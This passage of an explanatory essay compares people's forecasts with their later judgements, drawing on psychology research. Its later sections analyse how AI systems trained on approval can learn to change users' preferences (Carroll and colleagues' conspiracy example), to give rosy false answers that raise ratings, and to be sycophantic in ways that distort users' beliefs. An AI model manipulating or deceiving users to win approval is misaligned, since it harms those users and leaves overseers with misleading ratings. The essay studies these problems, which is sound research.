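The most recent meta-analysis of the peak-end rule supports it. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's later evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted the evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

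The two explanations are often hard to tell apart, because an experience with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too. Averaging would also explain the choice in the cold-water experiment, since the long trial was less painful on average. *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (Mason, Ward and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes duration neglect as a sign that people average the parts of an experience, when adding them up would usually summarise it better. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rely on only the peak and the end.

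The difference could matter a lot for a review. Suppose the buyer would rate each of her first 29 evenings with the television 8 out of 10, but it keeps crashing on the 30th, which she would rate 2. The average over all 30 evenings is 7.8. If she averages only the best evening and the last one, she will give the television a 5.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared people's ratings of their well-being during everyday life with their later summaries, in four samples totalling 1,889 people. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on the summaries, but the size of that influence depended on the wording of the question and on whether the researchers defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week.

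The background section of *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes two further limits. A study of three national samples found that people's average feeling over an ordinary day, weighted by time, best predicted their later evaluation of it, and that they largely ignored how the day had ended. Another study found that the influence of an experience's peak and end weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks afterwards, as people relied less on memories of particular moments and more on general knowledge. For example, a buyer asked in the spring about a television she returned at Christmas may remember mainly that its menus were awful.

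### Defending a choice

The buyer also chose this television herself, so when she reviews it she is partly judging her own decision. She can usually give reasons for it, but people can give reasons just as fluently for a choice they never made.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell. After each comparison, the shoppers were asked to try their favourite again and explain why they preferred it. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different jam or tea in each half. In one of each shopper's two comparisons, an experimenter secretly turned the jars upside down, so the shopper explained a preference for the jam or tea they had just rejected.

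Shoppers commented on only about 14% of the switches at the time. Hall and colleagues also counted a switch as detected if the shopper later said they had noticed it, or described the second sample as different, such as stronger or sweeter. By this broader measure, shoppers detected only 33% of the switches with jam and 32% of those with tea. No more than half noticed a switch between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Half the shoppers knew they would be taking their choice home, which the researchers had expected to make them more attentive. It made no difference with jam, and with tea these shoppers noticed less often than the others (20% against 46%).

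This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*. It makes the reasons people give for a preference less trustworthy. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, in which some people said they had chosen a face because of its earrings when the one they had actually chosen had none. But choice blindness doesn't show that people have no real preferences. With jam, shoppers detected switches more easily when they had rated the two samples further apart.

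Choosing something may make people like it more. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested this by asking people to rate several objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. The traditional explanation is that people adjust their tastes to justify their choice.

In 2008 Keith Chen objected that the same result could appear even if nobody's tastes had changed, and he and Jane Risen developed the argument in 2010. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 5 for a lamp, but random error leads her to rate both at 5.5 the first time. She chooses the toaster because she prefers it. Her second ratings will on average be 6 and 5, so the gap seems to have grown from 0 to 1. A man who prefers the lamp will choose it and show a growing gap too. Many of the studies made the problem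 worse by excluding people who chose the object they had rated lower, since those people were likely to have weak preferences.

Choice blindness experiments avoid this objection because the experimenter can decide which object people believe they chose. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive face from each of several pairs, secretly switched some of the choices, and later had them choose from the same pairs again. People chose their original face again 93% of the time when there had been no switch, but only 56% of the time when there had been one. Their real preference was for the face they first picked, so Chen's argument can't explain why so many later chose the other one.

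Gilbert and Ebert's experiment with art posters also largely avoids the problem of random error in the first ranking. Such error should have raised the chosen poster by about the same amount whether or not students could exchange it, but the poster rose only for students whose choice was final. A buyer may therefore like her television more because she chose it than she would if the shop had sent her the same set at random.

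### Judging a decision by its luck

Someone judging a decision afterwards knows how it turned out, but the person who made it did not. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to evaluate decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Students rated the doctor's reasoning more highly when the patient survived, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Psychologists call this error *outcome bias*. When asked whether outcomes should affect such judgements, students tended to say that they shouldn't.

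It was an error because the students already knew the odds. In ordinary life people often don't, and then an outcome is useful evidence. Suppose half of all shop assistants recommend televisions of which 5% break within a year, and the other half recommend televisions of which 15% do. If a buyer's set breaks, the chance that she had one of the worse assistants rises from 50% to 75%. If it doesn't break, the chance falls only to about 47%. She is right to trust the assistant less after a breakdown, but she learns very little from a year without one.

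Luck can also make the worse of two products look better. Suppose model A breaks in 5% of homes and model B in 10%, and we compare one owner of each. In 86% of such pairs, both products work or both break. In 9.5%, only B breaks, and in 4.5%, only A does. So when only one product breaks, the owners' reports favour the worse model about a third of the time, even if both owners report honestly and remember perfectly.

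Averaging over many owners reduces this error, but it does not remove an error that affects most owners in the same way. If people give too much weight to the end of an experience, and a software update breaks the menus on every set the day before the reviews are due, the average of a thousand reviews will still be too harsh.

### Misremembering the forecast

People could correct their forecasts if they noticed how wrong they had been, but this requires remembering both what they predicted and how they felt. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) tested whether people remember their predictions correctly.

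In the first study, 19 students who supported the Philadelphia Eagles in the 2005 Super Bowl predicted how happy they would be five days after a defeat. In the second, 73 supporters of John McCain predicted how happy they would be about Barack Obama's victory a week after the 2008 election. In a third, students predicted how much their enjoyment of a jellybean would depend on whether they had just eaten a flavour they liked or one they disliked. They tasted the jellybean about a month later. In all three studies, people were also asked afterwards what they had predicted.

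| | Forecast | Later report | Forecast as people recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagles supporters (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| McCain supporters (1 to 9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Effect of the previous jellybean (difference in ratings) | 29.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

Each time, people remembered their forecasts as closer to what happened than they had been. The Eagles supporters' forecasts were off by 0.94 points, but the forecasts they remembered making were off by only 0.42. In the jellybean experiment, the remembered forecasts had almost 90% less error than the original ones.

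When people forget how they expected to feel, they seem to reconstruct it from how they feel now. In June 2008, Meyvis and colleagues asked 52 students how happy they had expected to be if Obama won the Democratic nomination. Students listening to cheerful Mozart recalled expecting an average of 6.75 out of 9, while those listening to sombre Mahler recalled 5.54. The difference was only just statistically significant, but the music can't have affected what the students had expected months earlier.

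These false memories appear to hinder learning. In another study, 40 students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted how happy they would be at the end of the term with and without it. They expected it to make a large difference, but at the end of the term the 11 who had bought the item were no happier than the 29 who had not. Students who remembered their forecasts fairly accurately then lowered their estimate of how much purchases affect happiness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Those who remembered their forecasts badly lowered theirs by 0.27 points, which could easily be due to chance.

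The jellybean experiment tested this more directly. After the tasting, 22 of the students saw their original forecasts, on the pretext that the sheet happened to be in their folder. Everyone then made similar predictions about ice cream. Students who had seen the sheet predicted an effect 31.8 points smaller than they had for jellybeans, while the others predicted one 11.9 points smaller. So asking a buyer whether her television "met expectations" is a poor way to learn whether it did, because she may have revised her expectations. The shop would learn more by asking for a forecast at the checkout and showing it to her a month later.

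### Programmers who felt faster

People can also misjudge how useful something has been when they use it every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed a total of 246 real tasks from software projects they already worked on. For almost every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

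Before the study, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated the reduction at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The error in their estimates had therefore fallen by less than a tenth, from 43 percentage points before the study to 39 after it.

The measured times came from the programmers' own records of how long they worked on each task. They could evidently keep track of single tasks and still be wrong about the overall effect of AI. One reason may be that they did each task only once. A programmer who finishes in 70 minutes with AI can't see that the task would have taken 60 without it, just as the television buyer never sees the set she didn't buy. Working with AI may also have felt easier, and the programmers could easily have mistaken that for working faster.

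The tools in this trial are now old, and METR has since tried to update the result. From August 2025 it ran a similar experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and it published the results in February (METR, 2026). AI reduced the time needed by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first study, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

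METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 alone. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. People who turn down paid work to avoid losing a tool clearly value it, but we can't tell from their refusal how much time it saves them.

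METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because AI leads people to do more tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers, much like the students who saw their old jellybean forecasts. However, it acknowledges that its staff may have overcorrected or may do different work.

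METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot study that did not rely on such impressions. Researchers gave every participant the same task, making a program for training a model run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had an AI model, nobody had to agree to work without one, but the pilot also can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

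## Which judgement should count when they conflict

The television buyer's forecast and her review can each be wrong, so neither should automatically take priority. The reason they differ matters. She may have misjudged the television, or using it may have changed what she wants from one.

### Mistakes and changed values

Suppose she expected to rate the set 9 out of 10 because she thought it had 8K. It doesn't, and by the standards she had when she ordered it, it deserves a 4. But during the month she stops caring about resolution, and in her review she gives it a 7. Her rating has fallen by only 2 points, which hides two larger changes:

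forecast − review = (9 − 4) + (4 − 7) = 5 − 3 = 2

The 5 points come from her mistake about the television. The 3 points come from a change in her values, which raised her rating.

When someone was simply mistaken, her two judgements apply the same standard to the same thing, and she makes the later one with more evidence. That is a good reason to prefer it, unless errors of memory outweigh the extra evidence. When her values have changed, the two judgements apply different standards. A month of use teaches her a lot about the television, but it can't tell her whether she was wrong to care about resolution. (If she stopped caring because she can't see the difference from her sofa, and she had only ever wanted a better picture, that is another mistake about the television.)

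One way to tell the two apart is to ask what she would have said in the shop if she had known the facts. Any disagreement that remained would be a difference in values. Researchers can sometimes test this by giving people the missing information before they choose.

Some changes in values also look like improvements. In *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, Loewenstein and Ubel (2008) describe a wine connoisseur who enjoys a typical glass less than a novice does. They suspect that most connoisseurs wouldn't want their old tastes back. But a connoisseur makes that judgement with her new tastes, so it isn't enough to show that the new tastes are better.

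### The case for later judgements

Governments often value a project by asking people what they would pay for it. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore the alternative of measuring how people feel when they live with the results. The argument for doing so can be set out in four premises:

1. What matters about a policy is how good or bad it makes people's experience.
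2. Preferences are a reliable guide to this only if people predict their experience accurately.
3. People make systematic errors. They underestimate how far they will adapt, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.
4. Researchers can measure experience more directly, for example by asking people how they felt during each part of the previous day.

If all four are true, governments should rely on measured experience. Dolan and Kahneman apply similar reasoning to illness in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*. They argue that people's preferences are unlikely to give meaningful data about what it is like to live with different conditions.

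Loewenstein and Ubel see two further advantages in measuring experience. It can show that a choice was a mistake, which economists can never find if they assume that whatever people choose is best for them. It also allows comparisons between people who want different things. An addict and a non-addict have different preferences, but if the addict feels worse, we can say that he is worse off. Measuring experience would settle conflicts caused by changed values as well as those caused by mistakes.

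The argument for relying on later judgements holds only as far as they record experience accurately, and judgements made from memory may not. Its most doubtful premise is the first, that experience is what counts. People with paraplegia or kidney failure report moods close to those of healthy people. As Loewenstein and Ubel point out, a government that considered only experience might therefore treat a rise in paraplegia as almost harmless.

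Kahneman and colleagues' theory requires a separate judgement that experience is what matters. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) asked when anyone could make that judgement confidently, and provisionally concluded that there may be very few such cases, or none. One of his examples is Vincent van Gogh, who in the popular story struggled all his life without reward. Van Gogh's moments may have added up to less happiness than those of someone with an unremarkable life, but he might still have preferred his own life.

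Hausman (2010) likewise opposes replacing preference satisfaction with happiness as the aim of welfare economics, although he accepts that information about happiness is sometimes useful. Governments have made little use of the idea in its original form. In *Happiness fast and slow*, Frijters says he knows of no official evaluation of a well-being policy that uses a clear measure of momentary happiness.

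### The case for prior judgements

The opposing argument starts from autonomy:

1. People are entitled to pursue their own aims, as long as they don't wrong anyone else.
2. Those aims include things other than feeling good.
3. People sometimes knowingly give up happiness for these other things.

If so, someone who ends up less happy, as she expected to, has not shown that her choice was wrong.

The best-known support for the second premise is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things and not just experience doing them. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, many said they would stay.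 Part of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be a preference for the life one already has, which would make the example weaker support for the premise.

In a study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people compared two patients who would each spend their last 30 days in intensive care, one with worse pain control, less say over treatment and daily life, and less support for the family. Three-quarters of the respondents would give up some healthy life for a better death in at least one version. The median amount they would give up for improvements of every kind was 8.3 months. If people were adding up good and bad moments, the worse final month would have to be at least as bad as seven healthy months are good. It seems more likely that many of them cared about how a life ends for its own sake.

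The most thorough evidence for the third premise comes from Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*. They gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices, such as a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night or one paying $140,000 with six. Most said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier, and others answered only one of the questions. The two answers agreed 83% of the time, so expected happiness was a good guide to choice, but the disagreements were systematic. When students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% chose the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their interests, and only 3% did the reverse. As a check, the researchers also offered a choice between an apple and an orange, and only 5% of those answers conflicted, in no consistent direction.

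Benjamin and colleagues found that students' sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status all helped to explain their choices, even after allowing for expected happiness. Weakness of will does not seem to be the reason, because the main results held when the researchers instead used what people said they would want themselves to choose.

Only 7% of the students said that any such conflicts in their answers were mistakes, while 23% thought they would regret them. At least 16% therefore expected to regret a choice that they did not call a mistake. They seem to have expected to judge the choice unfavourably later, but concluded that this later judgement should not be decisive.

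The choices were imaginary, though, and people defend their decisions even when they have misremembered them. Some of the difference may also come from asking the same people both questions. The average gap between the share of people who chose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered each. Other psychologists interpret similar results as errors caused by giving too much weight to money and other things that are easy to count. Benjamin and colleagues' data can't rule this out, but they show that a choice and a forecast of happiness are different judgements. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that Kahneman later gave up on happiness.

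A more serious difficulty for the argument is that people keep their autonomy after they choose. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. Respecting her autonomy might mean refusing, as she first asked, or ordering the food. The premise that people may pursue their own aims does not determine which of her aims the assistant should follow.

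### Labour, disability and parenthood

A person's judgement can also change more than once. In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked 18 women how much they wanted to avoid pain in childbirth and how much they wanted to avoid anaesthesia. About a month before the birth and in early labour, they generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour their preferences moved towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia.

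The women's preferences seem to have depended on their present state, much as people's choice of snack depends on whether they are hungry. If they had merely underestimated the pain, their new preference should have lasted after the birth, unless they soon forgot how bad it had been. A lasting change in values doesn't explain why they changed back either. A woman in active labour knows best how much it hurts, but she may be poorly placed to consider anything else. A month later she knows how the birth went, but no longer feels the pain.

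Doctors still have a good reason to give her pain relief when she asks for it. She is the one in pain, and they need her consent now, whatever she said last month. That reason applies even if her present judgement is no more accurate than her earlier one. The decision would be harder if, like Alice, she had asked them in advance to ignore any change of mind.

Disability seems at first to be a clear case of a mistake. Patients generally rate life with their condition higher than healthy people do, and the patients have experience of it. Loewenstein and Ubel tested whether the patients' ratings were misleading:

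- To see whether patients put on a brave face, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease about their satisfaction with life. Half thought that the call came from their clinic, and half thought that it was a general survey by a university. Both groups gave similar answers.
- To see whether patients used rating scales differently, researchers had people with diabetes or emphysema, and healthy people, rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. The patients did not rate these differently, but they ranked their own condition as less severe.
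- To avoid relying on general impressions, researchers messaged dialysis patients and healthy people at random moments for a week. Their moods differed only slightly.

These results suggest that the public is mistaken about how it feels to live with such conditions. But patients living with these conditions also say they would give up part of their remaining life to be rid of them, which supports the public's view that the conditions are bad. Researchers asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, to imagine having 120 months to live. The median patient would give up 18 of those months to have normal bowel function again, despite reporting moods similar to other people's. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

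Loewenstein and Ubel also describe an experiment that gave people some of the missing information in advance, by asking them to think about good and bad events in their past and whether their feelings had faded faster than expected. Afterwards, people corrected their forecasts of how they would feel, giving higher ratings to life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In a further study, the same exercise had no significant effect on their preferences, measured by how much life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability.

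Loewenstein and Ubel's explanation is that people also value what they are able to do, even if they can be happy doing less. The judgements then conflict mostly because they answer different questions. Patients are the better guide to how a disability feels, but they agree with the public that being without one is worth a large sacrifice. A health service that used only mood ratings would miss this second judgement, which patients still make when they have the disability.

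The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that neither prior nor later judgements can settle some choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses people deciding whether to have a first child. They can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. She also imagines a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it, but perhaps only because becoming vampires changed what they enjoy. Their testimony is sincere and well informed, but you may still wonder why their tastes should count for you now.

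Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replies that we can treat uncertainty about our future values like any other uncertainty. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that parenthood will be worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that it will be worth −5, can give it an expected value of 5.5. She can base the percentages on what other parents report. To deal with changing values, Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the values of one's past, present and future selves. Paul worries that a person who decided this way would be relying on statistics about strangers to make a very personal choice. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like.

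Pettigrew's reply seems right about uncertainty, which people face in most decisions, but it leaves open how much weight each self should get. If a woman who wants no children would be delighted with one as soon as it arrived, the right choice depends almost entirely on those weights, which can't be determined by surveying parents.

Suppose a pill makes anyone who takes it permanently content and glad to have taken it. Users know exactly what it does, and their moment-to-moment ratings are high. Yet a person who cares about her work and friends could reasonably refuse it if she expected to lose interest in both. Now suppose the pill cures severe depression, and a patient who at first refused it is glad afterwards that a relative persuaded him to take it. The ratings before and after could be identical in the two cases, but most people would trust the later one only in the case of depression.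 They are relying on a view, which doesn't come from the ratings, about which state leaves a person better able to judge.

### When a system can change the person who judges it

Developers train AI systems to win approval, whereas nobody designs parenthood to make parents say they are glad. An AI system can raise later approval either by producing a better outcome or by changing what the person wants, and the later rating doesn't show which of these happened. An assistant would get a 7 for finding the buyer a television worth 7 by her original standards. It would also get a 7 for selling her one worth 4 and then persuading her not to care about resolution. An optimising system can learn whatever raises its score without intending to manipulate anyone, though whether AI use changes what people want in practice is a separate question.

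Carroll and colleagues state the problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. They replace it with a family of functions, Rθ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world. In some cases, which they call *normatively ambiguous*, no way of behaving is best according to every θ the person could reach.

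Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. As he is now, he scores this at −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores further exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to him now, and the system exposes him at each of T steps, his scores as he gives them add up to

−100 + 100(T − 1)

which is zero for two steps and positive for three or more. A system that maximises the total over a longer period will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best without it, influencing the person becomes optimal over a long enough period, because a lasting gain eventually outweighs any initial cost.

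They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count.

| Rule | Who scores each step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as she is at that step | Converts Bob, because he comes to approve |
| Final | The person as she is at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial | The person as she was at the start | Can prevent her from ever changing her mind |
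| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her values improve further, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how her values develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
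| Unambiguous benefit | Every state she could reach, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The initial rule, which corresponds to trusting prior judgements, can entrench the beliefs people start with, although it might seem to protect them from influence. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, a system trained under this rule will keep him one, and will even convert him back if he happens to recover. Asking him again later may not help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is.

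The initial rule can also push people away from the values it relies on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant following the initial rule encourages him. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores outcomes by his earlier preferences.

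The final rule relies on later judgements and has the opposite weakness, because it lets the system change people in any way as long as they approve afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this rule, because raters compare answers after reading them. But raters have only experienced the text at that point, so their rating of any advice in it is still a forecast of how following it would turn out.

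Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem. A short-sighted system has no incentive to spend several steps converting Bob for a later reward, but it may show him clickbait, which he enjoys now but which later makes him trust its recommendations less. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it also has more time to gain reward from changing him.

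The unambiguous-benefit rule, which Carroll and colleagues themselves propose, is the safest in principle. It allows a system to influence a person when every version of that person would accept the result, as might happen with a good tutor. It allows no influence on Bob, because each version of him would object to what the other wants.

These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes we know how a person would score everything in every state she could reach. Carroll and colleagues argue this strengthens their conclusion, because the rules conflict even with information that no developer has. They also retell Bob's story with the same numbers but make the influence seem desirable, much as the pill can be a sedative or a cure. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat both stories alike.

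They also suggest letting people judge the way their values change as well as the result. Someone might be happy to be argued out of a belief but object to being worn down until she gave it up. This would separate many of the cases that the eight rules treat alike. It would not fully resolve the conflict, because a person may approve of the method only after it has changed her values.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role and are agreed on by the people it affects, instead of with any one person's preferences. People would easily agree that a shopping assistant should not lie about 8K, and that rule would not require anyone to decide whether the buyer's forecast or her review should count. They would find it harder to agree on what Alice's assistant should do when she asks for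 fast food.

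## Training on ratings given before the consequences are known

A buyer who overestimates how much she will like a television makes one bad purchase. Her mistake can affect other buyers if developers train a shopping assistant on ratings of its answers that she and thousands of others gave before their televisions arrived. Some answers get high ratings because they lead people to expect too much, and training makes those answers more common.

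### Better ratings and worse purchases

A rating of advice that nobody has followed yet has two parts:

immediate rating = value of the outcome + error in the forecast

Training increases the total, whether the outcome improves or only the error grows.

The error depends on what the answer says, and training changes what answers say. If every answer caused the same error, it would do no harm, because raters who overestimated every television by 2 points would still prefer the best advice.

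Take again the buyer who needs an 8K television in a shop that has none. If she gets an answer that falsely promises her one, she expects an outcome worth 0.8. If she gets an honest answer, she can only hope to find one elsewhere, which she values at 0.1. Acting on the false answer, she pays for a television she can't use, an outcome worth −1, whereas after the honest answer she buys nothing, which is worth 0.

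| | Rosy answer | Honest answer | Chance that she prefers the rosy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% |
| After the outcome | −1 | 0 | 27% |

The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with a gap of 0.7 before the outcome and −1 after it. The example simplifies one by Liang and colleagues, who also trained models on both kinds of rating.

Even before the outcome, a third of raters would choose the honest answer, but training doesn't preserve that proportion. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. In the model that best balances score against this penalty, the odds of the rosy answer over the honest one are the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap in scores/β). The table assumes that the starting model gives the rosy answer 10% of the time and that the reward model has learned the gap of 0.7.

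| | Share of rosy answers | Average value buyers expect | Average value they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.5) | 31% | 0.32 | −0.31 |
| Weaker penalty (β = 0.2) | 79% | 0.65 | −0.79 |
| Weakest penalty (β = 0.1) | 99% | 0.79 | −0.99 |

As the developers optimise harder, the ratings improve but the purchases get worse. A developer who watched only the ratings would think that training was going well. If the reward model had instead learned the gap of −1 from judgements made after the outcome, a penalty of 0.2 would have left fewer than 0.1% of answers rosy.

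Optimisation also exaggerates errors unrelated to rosiness. Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers, and the reward model's scores for them contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The answer with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, because it is the one with the largest error in its favour. If the answers' quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, about half of the top answer's lead is real, so choosing it is still worthwhile. A rosy answer is worse because the same lie that raises its score also makes the purchase turn out badly.

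The incentive to mislead is strongest when the truth is unwelcome. If one of the televisions did have 8K, an honest recommendation would raise the buyer's hopes as much as a lie would, so immediate ratings would not favour the lie. The example also assumes that raters can't check the facts. A contractor with the specifications open would catch a lie about 8K, but would have nothing to look up when rating advice about a quarrel or a career.

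### Thumbs-up for distorted conversations

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, lets users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared these ratings with what had happened in the conversations. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's

- beliefs, as when Claude confirms a conspiracy theory;
- value judgements, as when a user lets Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person;
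- actions, as when a user asks Claude for a message to an ex-partner and sends it word for word.

Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, although this is a weak test on such a short scale. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of the conversations Anthropic sampled from one week in December 2025. It arose mostly through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much.

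The ratings came from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The table compares that average with the rates for conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion and for those with signs of actual distortion.

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distortion | Above average | Above average | Above average |
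| Signs that distortion had occurred | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

The low ratings in the bottom row are less informative than they look. The researchers usually couldn't see a user's values, so they often inferred from her expressions of regret that she had acted against them. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly". People who wrote that were unlikely to then click thumbs-up.

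Some people with distorted beliefs had apparently ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a theory that Claude had endorsed. Although they had already lived with some of the consequences, most still believed the theory, and they rated their conversations positively more often than the average user did.

Later judgements can evidently correct only the errors that people notice. In the example with the televisions, suppose the buyer discovers with probability q that her set doesn't have 8K, and otherwise goes on valuing it at 0.8. Her later rating of the rosy answer will average

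q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 1.8q

which is below the honest answer's 0 only if q is above about 44%. Waiting longer before asking her helps only if it gives her more chance to find out. A buyer who plugs in an 8K camera will find out the same day. Someone who wrongly believes that her colleagues are spying on her may never come across a test that she would accept as settling the matter.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence that people prefer distortion. Each thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, so the user may have liked something else in it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People asking about their relationships may rate more generously than people asking about broken code, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area. The sample also includes only people who chose to leave a rating, and it shows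 regret only if they expressed it in the same conversation. A user who sent a message that turned out badly and never came back would count as a case of potential distortion, perhaps with a thumbs-up.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared these conversations with the average for the whole period. More of them came from the later months, when users approved of more conversations of every kind, so their share of thumbs-up ratings would have been slightly above average even if users had no preference for them.

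### A preference model that made little difference

Developers normally train a model using scores from a reward model, also called a *preference model*, rather than thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Claude Opus 4.5 invented 3,600 conversations that each ended with an opportunity for distortion, such as a user asking the assistant to make a decision for her. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably drew a distorting reply from a model instructed to validate users and tell them what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported distortion.

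The test used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes N of the replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger N gives the model's scores more influence on the result. The share of distorting replies barely changed as N rose. It should have risen if the model scored such replies higher, in line with the preference that the thumbs-up data suggest, or fallen if it scored them lower.

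This is better than the thumbs-up data would lead us to expect, and it suggests that the other things a preference model learns can offset users' preference for agreement. But it also means that training on this model's scores would probably not remove distorting replies that a model already gives. The invented conversations don't represent ordinary use. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also mild optimisation compared with a full training run, which might reveal a preference too weak to show up here.

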